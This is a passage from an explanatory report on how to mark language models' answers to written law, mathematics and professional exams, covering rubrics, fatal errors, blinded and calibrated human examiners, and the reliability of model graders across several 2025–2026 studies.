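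A rubric may need to define errors grave enough to fail the script, because ordinary deductions may not be enough. A long answer can collect many points and still recommend a drug to which the patient is allergic. In a HealthBench-style rubric with 60 positive points, an answer that meets every positive criterion but makes a −10 error scores 50/60, or 83%. A Polish examining committee failed three model-written judgments for errors of this kind, although a model grader gave them high marks.

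When an error is serious enough to fail a script on its own, the rubric can cap the score below the pass mark, or record the fail separately and leave the points unchanged. A separate record is clearer because readers can see that a script scored 83% and failed for a stated reason. Examiners disagree about which errors are this serious, so they need to agree on a list before marking.

The list should be short. If a rubric lists five such errors and a grader wrongly finds each in 2% of sound scripts, about 10% of sound scripts will fail by mistake (1 − 0.98⁵), assuming the grader's mistakes are independent. A second examiner should therefore confirm every finding that would fail a script.

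### How much a rubric improves agreement

Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than any other design choice to bring a model grader closer to human graders. The clearest test is *GradeLegal*, in which Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models the same student scripts from German law examinations with four sets of instructions. One set was minimal, and the other three were more specific and came with a rubric, a reference answer or both.

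They measured agreement with human marks using quadratic weighted kappa, which weights a four-mark gap sixteen times as heavily as a one-mark gap. German law exams use a marking scale from 0 to 18.

| Model and subject | Minimal instructions | With rubric | With reference answer | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, criminal law | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5, public law | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
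| Gemini 2.5 Pro, criminal law | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public law | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1, public law | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The rubric helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than the reference answer did, and both together helped most. GPT-5.1 graded worse with either one and worst with both. The extra material may have made it consistently too harsh or too generous, which lowers weighted kappa even if the grader ranks the scripts well. An evaluator cannot assume that a rubric that works with one model will work with its successor.

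The study used only two legal cases, with 71 take-home scripts in criminal law and 16 timed scripts in public law. The public-law instructor wrote the rubric and also set the marks against which the models were compared, so close agreement partly means a model followed one person's standard. In criminal law, research assistants had marked the scripts using a reference answer before a legal expert wrote the rubric for this study. Models given the rubric were therefore applying a scheme the human graders had never used, which may partly explain the lower figures. The take-home scripts were also about four times as long as the timed ones.

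On four US law-school finals that Nagl reviews, GPT-5's marks also correlated more strongly with the professor's when it had the professor's rubric (0.78–0.93, compared with 0.66–0.80 without it). Human marks varied less with a rubric too. In the study that supplied the German public-law scripts, the spread of marks was 2.94 points in a group with a marking scheme and 5.25 in a group without one.

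However, agreement can also improve because a rubric omits an important issue and every grader who follows it ignores that issue. One check is to ask an examiner to rank a few scripts without the rubric, then investigate any large differences from the ranking based on rubric scores.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Lawyers may recognise good work more easily than they can break it into criteria. The strongest evidence for this comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 legal tasks and their expert-written rubrics from a private benchmark made by Harvey, a legal AI company. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth, precision and judgement.

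Fifty-one practising lawyers took part. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them two at a time and chose the better of each pair. The study tested which method would recover the intended order of the answers.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
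| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap in the first row is larger than it would be for a single lawyer. Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements on each task before calculating the correlation, with an average of 17 choices for each pair of quality levels. If each choice has a 66.9% chance of being right and the choices are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling can therefore turn modest individual accuracy into an almost perfect ranking. The rubrics' average scores still often put the levels in the wrong order.

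When Yang and colleagues compared the answers' scores on individual positive criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics may have been too coarse to tell the answers apart, or the "excellent" answers may have covered much the same points as the others.

Length explains a large part of the pairwise result. The answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang and colleagues then had the weaker answers rewritten to be longer than the excellent ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. Preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers chose the supposedly weaker answer more often than not.

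Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Under that assumption, half the fall, or 13.3 points, is associated with length. This is about 66% of the original preference, which was 20.3 points above chance. Some of that effect may reflect better content in the longer answers.

Nagl's main objection is that the quality levels were artificial. The instructions raised or lowered every aspect of an answer together, while a real script may analyse one issue well and miss another, and rubrics are designed to detect that unevenness. Yang and colleagues tested part of this objection with answers of mixed quality, and GPT-5.4 still recovered the intended order more often with pairwise choices (58%) than with rubrics (45%). Yang and colleagues did not repeat that test with lawyers.

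It is also unclear whether the intended order was right. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of experience agreed with it in only 55.7% of their pairwise choices, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Seven people are too few to settle this, but their choices are a reason not to treat the instructions given to Claude as a true measure of legal quality.

The study still found a problem with negative points. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, better answers earned more positive points on average but also lost more to deductions. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks in which excellent answers had higher average scores than intermediate ones from 37% to 83%, but made little difference to the lawyers' scores. An evaluator who uses a model grader should therefore report positive and negative points separately and have an examiner check whether the deductions were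 for real errors.

The larger problem with using pairwise choices in an examination is that they produce only a ranking, with no pass mark. The Stanford professors' preference for AI answers, for example, could not show whether those answers would have passed. Nagl points out that a bare preference also gives a candidate no reasons for the result.

An evaluator could compare model scripts with human scripts that examiners have already placed at the pass mark. A model that usually wins those comparisons probably deserves to pass, if the scripts are of similar length. Asking examiners to give a reason for each criterion would supply some of the missing explanation, but Nagl found no tests of this combined method. For now, a rubric is the better basis for deciding whether a model passes, while pairwise choices are useful for ranking models whose rubric scores are nearly equal.

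## Choosing, blinding and calibrating human examiners

Even with a good rubric, someone has to decide whether a particular sentence earns the mark. An evaluator who uses people for this needs qualified examiners, evidence that they mark in much the same way, and a procedure that keeps them from knowing which scripts a model wrote.

### Who can mark

| Examiners | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
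| Official examiners | Know the standard and how colleagues apply it | Few and busy, and may need the examining body's permission |
| Licensed practitioners | Know what a client or patient would need | May never have marked a beginner's script |
| Teachers of the subject | Mark students regularly | May expect the content of their own course |
| Paid annotators | Available quickly and in large numbers | Qualifications vary and are hard to check |

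Official examiners are the best people to judge whether a model passed, because a pass mark means little without the standard they apply. The three examiners in the Thai bar study were practising lawyers who had all marked bar scripts under the same regulation.

Unqualified people can often tell a good script from a bad one, but possibly for the wrong reasons. In *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968), 16 US law schools put the same one-hour contracts question in their final exams. The professor at each school supplied five answers, and every professor then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. Two laymen also graded them, and their average grades correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average. Combining each student's law school admission test score with the length of the answer gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.68, without anyone having to read the answers.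 The laymen may have been rewarding full, fluent writing more than good law. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so unqualified annotators are a particularly risky choice for marking their answers.

Examiners' independence from the developer also matters, because the developer's employees have a reason to want the model to pass and may recognise its style. A developer can pay for the marking without choosing the examiners, for example by giving the money to an examining body or a university, fixing the fees in advance and agreeing that the marks will be published whatever they are.

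How examiners are paid affects how carefully they read. If a script needs 12 minutes but the fee covers only 5, examiners will skim, and some may paste the script into a chatbot. An hourly rate, or a fee based on a timed trial, reduces that temptation. Akarajaradwong and colleagues paid their Thai examiners the Bar Council's standard rate.

### How far experts disagree

In the 1968 study mentioned earlier, Klein and Hart found that a single professor's grades had a reliability (intraclass correlation) of 0.58, while the panel's average reached 0.96. They concluded that the professors agreed closely, whereas Nagl cites the same 0.58 as evidence that graders disagree. Both readings are reasonable, since 0.58 is high enough for a panel's average to be reliable but too low for one person's mark to decide whether a candidate passes.

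The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two figures. If one examiner's marks have reliability r, the average of k examiners has reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nagl counts 17 professors, which gives 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96. Counting 16 professors, one per school, also gives 0.96 after rounding.

The table gives the formula's results for smaller panels. The last column shows the typical error in the average mark, assuming the real differences between scripts have a standard deviation of 3 marks.

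| Examiners | Reliability of their average | Typical error in marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.6 |

Three examiners are a sensible target for long written answers. Adding a second and third examiner reduces the error by more than a mark in total, while adding four more reduces it by only about another half a mark. An examination with many questions needs fewer examiners per question, because some of the errors cancel out in the total. They cancel much less if one harsh examiner marks all of a candidate's answers.

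The formula assumes that the extra examiners are as reliable as the first and that their errors are independent. Averaging does not remove a preference that all the examiners share. The professors' average grades had a correlation of 0.56 with the length of the answer and 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting. Better students may have had more to write, but handwriting is irrelevant to contract law. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, analysed 79 answers to the common question. High grades went to students who showed legal skill by concentrating on the major issues and arguing both sides while pushing for one conclusion, but also to those who used legal jargon.

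A reliability coefficient can also hide differences in how severely examiners mark. If one examiner gives every script two marks fewer than another, they rank the scripts identically, and some coefficients will show perfect agreement. The difference hardly matters for a ranking of models, but it can decide whether a model passes. Evaluators should report each examiner's average mark next to the coefficient.

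Other studies found wide disagreement. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had many judges grade the same student papers, and more than half the variation in the grades came from random error or individual judges' preferences. Nagl cites a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts, with a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. The gap is this large partly because so many people marked each script. If the marks were roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation was just under 2 points, and two randomly chosen markers would differ by about 2 points on average.

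### Calibrating examiners and checking their marks

In a calibration exercise, examiners mark the same few scripts, compare their marks and settle how to apply the rubric. Light, Reshetar and Shoemaker (2024) describe the system that NCBE designed for the NextGen bar examination. For each question, graders receive a rubric and sample answers with notes that explain their scores, and they grade 5 to 10 practice answers before grading real ones.

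Examiners can become harsher or more lenient as they tire, even after a short exercise at the start. NCBE therefore hides answers with known scores among the real ones. Light and Shoemaker report in the winter 2025–2026 issue of The Bar Examiner that drift in scoring was hard to detect and correct in the early trials, which had only a handful of these check answers and no calibration. The current system alerts graders when their scores begin to drift.

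An evaluator can do the same on a small scale by making every tenth script a check script. If an examiner's mark for a check script is too far from the agreed mark, the examiner should stop, discuss the difference and re-mark everything since the last check script they marked correctly. The check scripts must be different from the calibration scripts, or examiners will recognise them.

Drift is especially harmful when the model scripts are all marked together. Suppose an examiner becomes one mark harsher halfway through a pile of 60 scripts. If the 10 model scripts are at the end, each loses a full mark, while the 50 human scripts lose 0.4 marks on average. Shuffling the pile would make the expected loss the same for both groups.

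In cross-marking, two or more examiners mark the same script independently. The second examiner must not see the first mark because, as Nagl notes, graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. Many universities use moderation instead. At the University of Reading, where researchers secretly submitted AI answers to real exams, a moderator reviewed all the failed scripts and a random sample of the marked scripts. Moderation takes less work and catches some mistakes, but it doesn't measure how closely two independent examiners would agree.

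When two examiners' marks are too far apart, someone has to adjudicate. Under the NextGen system, if the gap exceeds a set tolerance, either a team leader reviews the answer or the graders discuss it. Averaging the marks is a poor substitute. If one examiner gives 4 out of 24 because the answer misses the main issue, and another gives 14 because it discusses that issue under a different name, an average of 9 represents neither view. The evaluator should keep the original marks and calculate agreement from those, since reconciled marks will agree almost perfectly.

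The Bar Examiner's *Regrading Essays and MPTs* advises anyone who regrades papers to consider those just above the pass mark as well as those just below it. If examiners re-mark a model's papers only when it narrowly fails, luck in the second marking can change the result only in the model's favour.

Adjudication is harder when examiners rank scripts. Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel does not regrade individual bar essays, because regrading one would mean regrading the entire pool. An evaluator who uses ranking should settle examiners' disagreements before converting the ranks into marks.

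Double marking takes examiners' time, though perhaps less than it seems. Light and colleagues expected that grading every NextGen answer twice would at first take about as many hours as grading the older examination once. In the field test, 61 volunteers graded more than 37,000 answers, or about 600 each. A model evaluation may involve only a few hundred answers, so double marking is usually feasible.

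### Blinding examiners

An examiner who knows that a machine wrote a script may look harder for invented cases, or be more impressed by an ordinary argument. Blind marking prevents this only if nothing else reveals the author.

The first step is to mix the model scripts with human ones. If every script comes from a model, examiners will quickly guess what they are reading and will have no sense of what a candidate can write in the time allowed. The human scripts should cover a range of ability. Model scripts should be a small share of the total, because one model's answers to the same question can look alike.

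All scripts need the same format. Linn and colleagues found that scripts with poor handwriting tended to get lower grades, so typed AI answers would have an advantage over handwritten human ones. Copying the AI answers out by hand removes that advantage, but examiners may notice that several candidates share the same handwriting, so typing up every script is safer. The typist should keep the candidates' own mistakes, and a second person should check each copy against the original, since a missing "not" can reverse a legal conclusion.

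Removing telltale phrasing is harder, because editing a script can change its quality. Editors can safely remove formatting symbols, an opening remark to the user or a sentence identifying the writer as an AI. Rewriting stock phrases or inserting spelling mistakes goes too far, because examiners would then be marking the editor's work as well as the model's. It is better to give every model the same prompt instruction to write in an examination style, and to record each deletion.

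The evaluator then replaces names with codes and shuffles the scripts, ideally in a different order for each examiner. Shuffling each question separately also helps, because an examiner who suspects that an AI wrote one answer will not automatically suspect the same candidate's other answers. Someone who does no marking should keep the list that links codes to candidates.

Finally, once all the marks are in, the evaluator should ask each examiner which scripts they think a machine wrote and how sure they are. Asking earlier would encourage them to hunt for machine-written scripts while marking. If 8 of 50 scripts come from models and an examiner names 8, random guessing would get 1.3 right on average, and five or more right only about once in 800 tries. If the examiner gets five right, the blinding has failed for that person, and the evaluator should compare the marks this examiner gave those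 scripts with the marks the others gave them.

Whether examiners should know that some scripts are machine-written is debatable. Keeping it secret gives the most natural marking but deceives people who are helping the evaluator. Telling them that some scripts may come from models is more honest, but they may then start looking for those scripts. An evaluator who keeps it secret should have someone independent approve the plan and should give the examiners a full explanation afterwards.

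### Two blind tests at universities

In the best-known blind test, run in summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 sets of answers written by GPT-4 to online exams in five psychology modules at the University of Reading, where real students submitted 1,134 (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The researchers used special student accounts and edited the text only to remove unrequested reference lists and format the essays. They kept the share of AI scripts at around 5% in each module, partly because they worried that unedited answers would resemble one another.

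Markers raised no concern about 94% of the AI submissions. They flagged four, and mentioned AI for only two of those. On average, the AI submissions scored about half a degree class (roughly five percentage points) higher than the students' work. They scored lower than the students' work in the one final-year module, but that result is based on three essays.

Markers may have suspected some of the scripts counted in the 94% figure. Flagging a script meant reporting a student for poor practice or misconduct, and a marker who was 60% sure might reasonably have let it go. A confidential question after marking would have been a more sensitive test. The students also sat these exams at home with internet access, so some of the "human" scripts may have been partly written by AI. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the study shows that a large blind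 test is possible within a normal examination. The university brought in paid markers for the extra work, and the researchers explained the study to the regular markers afterwards.

Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating undergraduate mathematics examinations in the era of generative AI*, disguised their scripts more carefully. They used all eight core first-year mathematics exams at a UK university, which contained 33 questions. In March 2025 they collected five answers to each question from the model then behind ChatGPT. They copied these by hand into 40 exam scripts and added scans of them to the students' scripts on the marking platform. As far as the researchers know, none of the markers noticed them.

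ChatGPT averaged 71.1 out of 100, and the 128 students who sat all eight papers averaged 69.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Results varied widely between papers.

| Paper | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 |

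The model scored low in Integration largely because of answers that relied on results students normally learn in the third year. Markers who expected a first-year proof gave these little credit. The students knew what they could assume, but the prompt only told the model to answer as a UK mathematics undergraduate, without specifying the year or including any course notes. The score therefore probably understates the model's ability at integration. Walker and colleagues call their results a crude lower bound for the same reason.

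The researchers also report that ChatGPT's overall marks were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 compared with 15.1 for the students. Much of this difference comes from how they built each simulated set of papers. They combined independent answers, so high and low marks largely cancelled out. Students' averages stay far apart because a strong student tends to do well on all eight papers and a weak one badly.

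### The Thai bar study

Akarajaradwong and colleagues combined most of these precautions in one study. In early 2026, the 42 law students and practitioners sat three essay questions on partnership and company law, each worth 10 marks. They had three hours, wrote by hand under supervision and could not use electronic aids. To keep the examiners unaware of the eight models, the team transcribed the models' answers into the same booklet format, gave every booklet a code and shuffled them.

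| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Average of the 8 models | 3.00 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 13.12 |
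| Average of the 42 people | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |

The one-mark lead over the human average could easily be chance, because there were only eight models and the totals were so spread out. The best person scored 21, and the two best models each scored 20.

The table shows three of the eight models at or above the conventional pass mark of 15, although the study's text reports two passes. Three of eight is 37.5%, almost the same as the human pass rate of 35.7% (15 of 42). The text's figure of 25% would make the models look noticeably worse.

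Question 1 caused the models the most trouble. One of three partners in a grilled-chicken business buys 100,000 baht of chicken after the other two object, and the candidate must say whom the supplier can hold liable. The answer is all three. The rule against overriding a partner's objection applies only among the partners, while the supplier can rely on the rule that ordinary business purchases bind them all. Models that discussed only one of these rules lost most of the marks.

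These scores probably understate what the models could do. Each model answered each question once, without examples, tools or legal texts, and was told to write flowing prose in the style of a student's handwritten answer. Those conditions are fairly close to a candidate's, but the study was not designed to find each model's best performance. It also used three questions, while a real session of the Thai bar has ten, so the scores give only a rough idea of whether a model would pass.

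Each examiner marked one question for all 50 candidates. This makes the comparison between models and people fair, because a harsh examiner affects both, but it makes a comparison with the pass mark less reliable. To see how much the choice of examiner mattered, the team had the other two examiners independently mark the answers of five candidates, including Claude 4.6 Opus. This gave 15 answers with three marks each.

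The examiners' overall alpha of 0.36 reflects a dispute over question 2. In that question, a company has replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette has not yet published it. Two of the old directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them, and the seller wants the company to pay. The seller can recover the price under section 1023/1 of the code because it acted in good faith. Three of the five candidates reached this conclusion without citing that section.

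| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |

All three examiners agreed that the conclusions were right. Under the Bar Council's regulation, a right conclusion earns 0–1 marks if the reasoning is unusable and 7–8 if it is good. The regulation has no rule for which band applies when an answer has the right idea but omits the section number. Examiner A thought the omission was fatal, while B and C gave such answers substantial credit. Both readings are defensible, but a candidate with 10 marks from the other two questions would pass with B's 7 and fail with A's 1.

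Without those three answers, alpha rises from 0.36 to 0.73. The 95% interval for the original figure is −0.09 to 0.71, so 15 answers are far too few for a precise estimate. They were still enough to reveal the gap in the regulation, and finding such gaps may be the most useful result of a small round of cross-marking.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of how much more efficient it is to fix the rule than to hire more examiners. If alpha stands in for the reliability of one examiner, a panel would need about seven people to reach a reliability of 0.80 at the original level of agreement. At the 0.75 that the examiners reached on the other two questions, a panel of two would reach 0.86. The larger panel would also not settle whether the missing section is fatal, because its average would depend on how many members happened to agree with A.

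Akarajaradwong and colleagues reasonably left out calibration, because they wanted to measure how examiners disagree without it. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model passes should calibrate the examiners, since a trial round would probably have exposed the dispute before it affected any results.

The team also gave 26 model graders the 15 answers, the question, the regulation and the reference answer. None reproduced A's reading. On the three disputed answers, 22 models gave average marks of 5 or more, which the study classes as in or near the range B and C used. Three others averaged between 4.5 and 5. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A with an average of 2.33, but its individual marks were 1, 0.5 and 5.5, so it did not apply A's rule consistently.

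Some of the 22 models also departed from the majority view. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave the first answer 5.5 or 6, in the range for "acceptable" reasoning, which no examiner had chosen. The three models' marks had an alpha of 0.77 across the 15 answers, much higher than the examiners' 0.36. A panel of models can therefore look more dependable than a panel of examiners even when its marks don't reflect a reading that a qualified examiner holds. Anyone validating a model grader needs to check for this.

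Models that scored higher on the examination were not obviously better at grading. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest examination score of the eight models, but its marks had a correlation of 0.75 with examiner C's, compared with 0.72 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Opus's marks correlated much more strongly with examiner B's, at 0.74 against 0.48 for Grok. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so it could not distinguish an average script from a slightly better one.

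An evaluator who finds a dispute like this should ask the examining body for a ruling and apply it to every script, human and model. If the body will not give one, the evaluator should report the result under both readings. A majority vote would make B and C's reading the rule, although the examining body never adopted it.

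## Using a model as the grader and checking it

Human examiners are slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a language model mark the scripts instead. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, put the cost of marking 1,000 school exam papers at between $1 and $120, depending on the model. At that price, an evaluator can afford to have every answer marked several times. It is harder to establish whether the model gives the same marks as a qualified examiner would.

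### What the grader receives and returns

A model grader receives the question, the candidate's answer and usually a description of what a good answer contains. Fox and colleagues added only a one-line instruction to mark against the scheme, and the model returned a single whole-number mark. Other graders return a mark and a list of faults for each criterion.

A small model may be good enough to grade answers if it has a good marking scheme. In the Taiwanese study described earlier, Lin compared six cheap graders with six from the top of the same two model families, and the two groups gave almost the same marks on average. Replacing the two most expensive of the cheap graders with the two cheapest changed an answer's mark by an average of 1.9% of full marks.

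Lin also had the six cheap graders re-mark the answers to 12 of the questions with less guidance. Their agreement (intraclass correlation) was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither, agreement fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 7.4% of the total. Even then, the graders could tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question, presumably because they could solve it themselves.

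Al Zubaer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rubric helped GPT-5 more than the reference answer did in German law exams. The type of question may explain the difference, since an official answer covers most of what matters in a short geography question but much less in a legal opinion. Three of Lin's 12 questions were essays with no official answer, and no level of guidance helped the graders separate the writers on them. For long answers, it is safer to supply both a rubric and a reference answer and test the combination.

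**One verdict or one per criterion** *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared grading methods on four sets of expert-marked work. One set had 48 biology answers, each with its own list of up to 22 required items. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the marking scale.

| Grader | Whole list in one call | A separate call for each item |
|---|---|---|
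| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

Separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. With 48 answers, only Haiku's improvement is clearly more than noise. On school essays, Dev and colleagues had a model split a general rubric into smaller criteria, and GPT-4o's error rose from 11.9% to 15.5%. Because a model wrote those criteria and the team tuned the criteria's weights on invented essays, this result provides little evidence about criteria written by an examiner.

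A sensible default for a strong model is one call that returns a verdict on every criterion. An examiner can then see where the marks came from, though the total may not be more accurate. Nagl also suggests requiring the grader to quote the passage that earns each mark and having a program confirm that the passage is in the script. This can catch invented quotations, but a person still has to judge whether the quoted passage deserves the mark.

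Recent models usually give the same mark when they grade an answer twice. In Lin's study, 73% of repeated gradings were identical. But in three of 288 cases, a grader gave an official answer zero on one run and full marks on the other two. Taking the median of three runs removes errors like these, but not mistakes the grader makes every time.

Nagl advises computing totals in code because models make mistakes in addition. The program should also check that each mark is within its permitted range. In the Polish study described below, the grader's output form had two similarly named fields for style, one worth up to 10 points and the other up to 1. The grader put the larger mark in one field for one script and in the other field for the other two scripts. The totals happened to be correct, but any analysis of the separate criteria would have been wrong.

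### A strict grader and a generous one

Shetty and colleagues had both a certified CFA grader and GPT-4.1 mark the written half of a mock Level III paper. Each of 23 models answered 43 questions, for a total of 989 answers. The human grader gave an average mark of 68.4%, and GPT-4.1 gave 62.8%. The two gave the same mark to 70.4% of the answers.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the questions were worth only about 3.5 marks each. The study's reported variance implies that the two graders were typically about two marks apart when they disagreed. If 63% is the pass standard for the written half alone, 16 of the 23 models passed on the human's marks, but only 11 passed on GPT-4.1's.

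Shetty and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap. They had prompted GPT-4.1 to be strict and to withhold partial credit unless the scheme allowed it, and the reference answers were shorter than the models' answers. Neither reason has been tested, though re-marking the same answers with a neutral prompt would be an easy test of the first. The study also had only one human grader, who may have been lenient.

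GPT-4.1 also received the candidates' reasoning where it was available, much as the grader in Patel and colleagues' study marked visible working. If the human grader did not see that reasoning, the two graders were marking different material, and GPT-4.1 could reward a point missing from the final answer or penalise a mistake that the candidate later corrected.

In Poland the error was much larger and went the other way. Applicants to the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, must draft a judgment from a case file. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave the 2025 exam paper to three models. The official committee and GPT-4o each marked the judgments. A pass required 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

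| Judgment written by | Legal provisions, out of 30: committee | Legal provisions, out of 30: GPT-4o | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish open model | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o had the committee's criteria and a list of 12 correct findings, but it still missed errors it should have caught using the list. None of its comments mention that all three judgments named a three-member panel when the case and the list called for a single member.

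GPT-4o identified another error but gave it far too little weight. The case depended on whether the contracting authority should have asked a bidder for missing documents, and Bielik applied the wrong paragraph of the relevant article. The committee considered this a misunderstanding of the central issue, but GPT-4o called it "a minor discrepancy" and deducted two of the 30 points. Its instructions did not specify how many points each of the 12 findings was worth or which errors should fail the script, so it had to determine both.

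The committee knew that machines had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher, but bias is unlikely to account for gaps of 51 to 77 points. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only three scripts and one grader, the 2024 model GPT-4o. It shows that a grader can fail this badly even when given the right answer, but not how often that happens. The study also didn't have GPT-4o mark any human judgments. If GPT-4o had also given 90 points to a judgment that the committee passed, that would have shown that its marks carried almost no information.

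### Why the 2026 studies seem to disagree

Fox and colleagues report much better results. They work for Medly AI, which makes mock papers for GCSEs, the national exams that most pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners independently marked 32,534 answers to 328 questions. In each subject, the best model's marks agreed with the examiners' marks more closely than the examiners' marks agreed with each other, as measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

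| Subject | Best model with each examiner, on average | The two examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Science | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can beat that standard without being better than the examiners' joint judgement. Each examiner's marks contain random error, and when two examiners are compared, both sets of errors reduce the agreement. If two examiners correlate at 0.65, a marker with no random error would correlate with each of them at about √0.65, or 0.81. The best English model falls between these two figures, which would make it somewhat more consistent than a single examiner, but the English result is based on only eight questions.

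OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a team led by the University of Cambridge, is much less encouraging. The team collected 761 psychology essays submitted for real assessments at three UK universities and combined the marks that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave them.

| University | Same degree class as the official mark | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
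| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The report's summary rounds the range to 35–65%. ai@cam, the Cambridge initiative that funded the work, considers this too low for confident use. Lin concludes that cheap graders are reliable once they have a rubric. These three findings can look contradictory, and there are at least three possible explanations.

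Nearly all of the conflict between Lin and OpRaise comes from what they compared the models' grades against. Lin measured whether models agree with one another, and no human marked the answers. Its six cheap graders had an intraclass correlation of 0.922. OpRaise's three models had a similar correlation, 0.91, but their grades often differed from the universities' grades. Judged only by agreement between models, the psychology graders would also have looked excellent.

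The measure used also makes OpRaise's results look worse than the GCSE results. Fox and colleagues knew how closely their examiners agreed, while OpRaise had one official mark for each essay. Matching degree classes is also a strict test, because most classes are ten marks wide, so two graders whose marks are five apart have roughly an even chance of choosing different classes. Two human examiners might not match much more often than the models did at Cambridge or Nottingham.

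The essay format alone does not explain the poor psychology results. Essays are harder to mark consistently than maths, for both people and models, but the GCSE models had their largest advantage over a second examiner in English.

The range of students probably matters more. Fox and colleagues sampled answers from across the full range of attainment, while students on one degree course tend to be closer together. In a simple model, reliability is:

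variance between scripts / (variance between scripts + variance of the marking errors)

Equally accurate marking has lower reliability when the scripts vary less in quality. If marking errors have a standard deviation of 6 marks, reliability is 144/180, or 0.80, when the scripts' true marks have a standard deviation of 12, and 36/72, or 0.50, when they have a standard deviation of 6. This may be why Cambridge and Nottingham have the same average difference in marks but very different kappas. It cannot explain the Manchester Metropolitan result, where the marks themselves were further apart.

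The difference in rubrics is a plausible reason for the gap. Most GCSE questions come with a mark scheme that says what earns each mark, while the psychology graders had at most a general description of each grade for 87 different assignments. Lin's experiment supports this explanation, since agreement fell sharply when the graders had nothing specific to mark against. But models marked GCSE English well even though the sample question also used general level descriptions, so a specific rubric often helps but is not always necessary.

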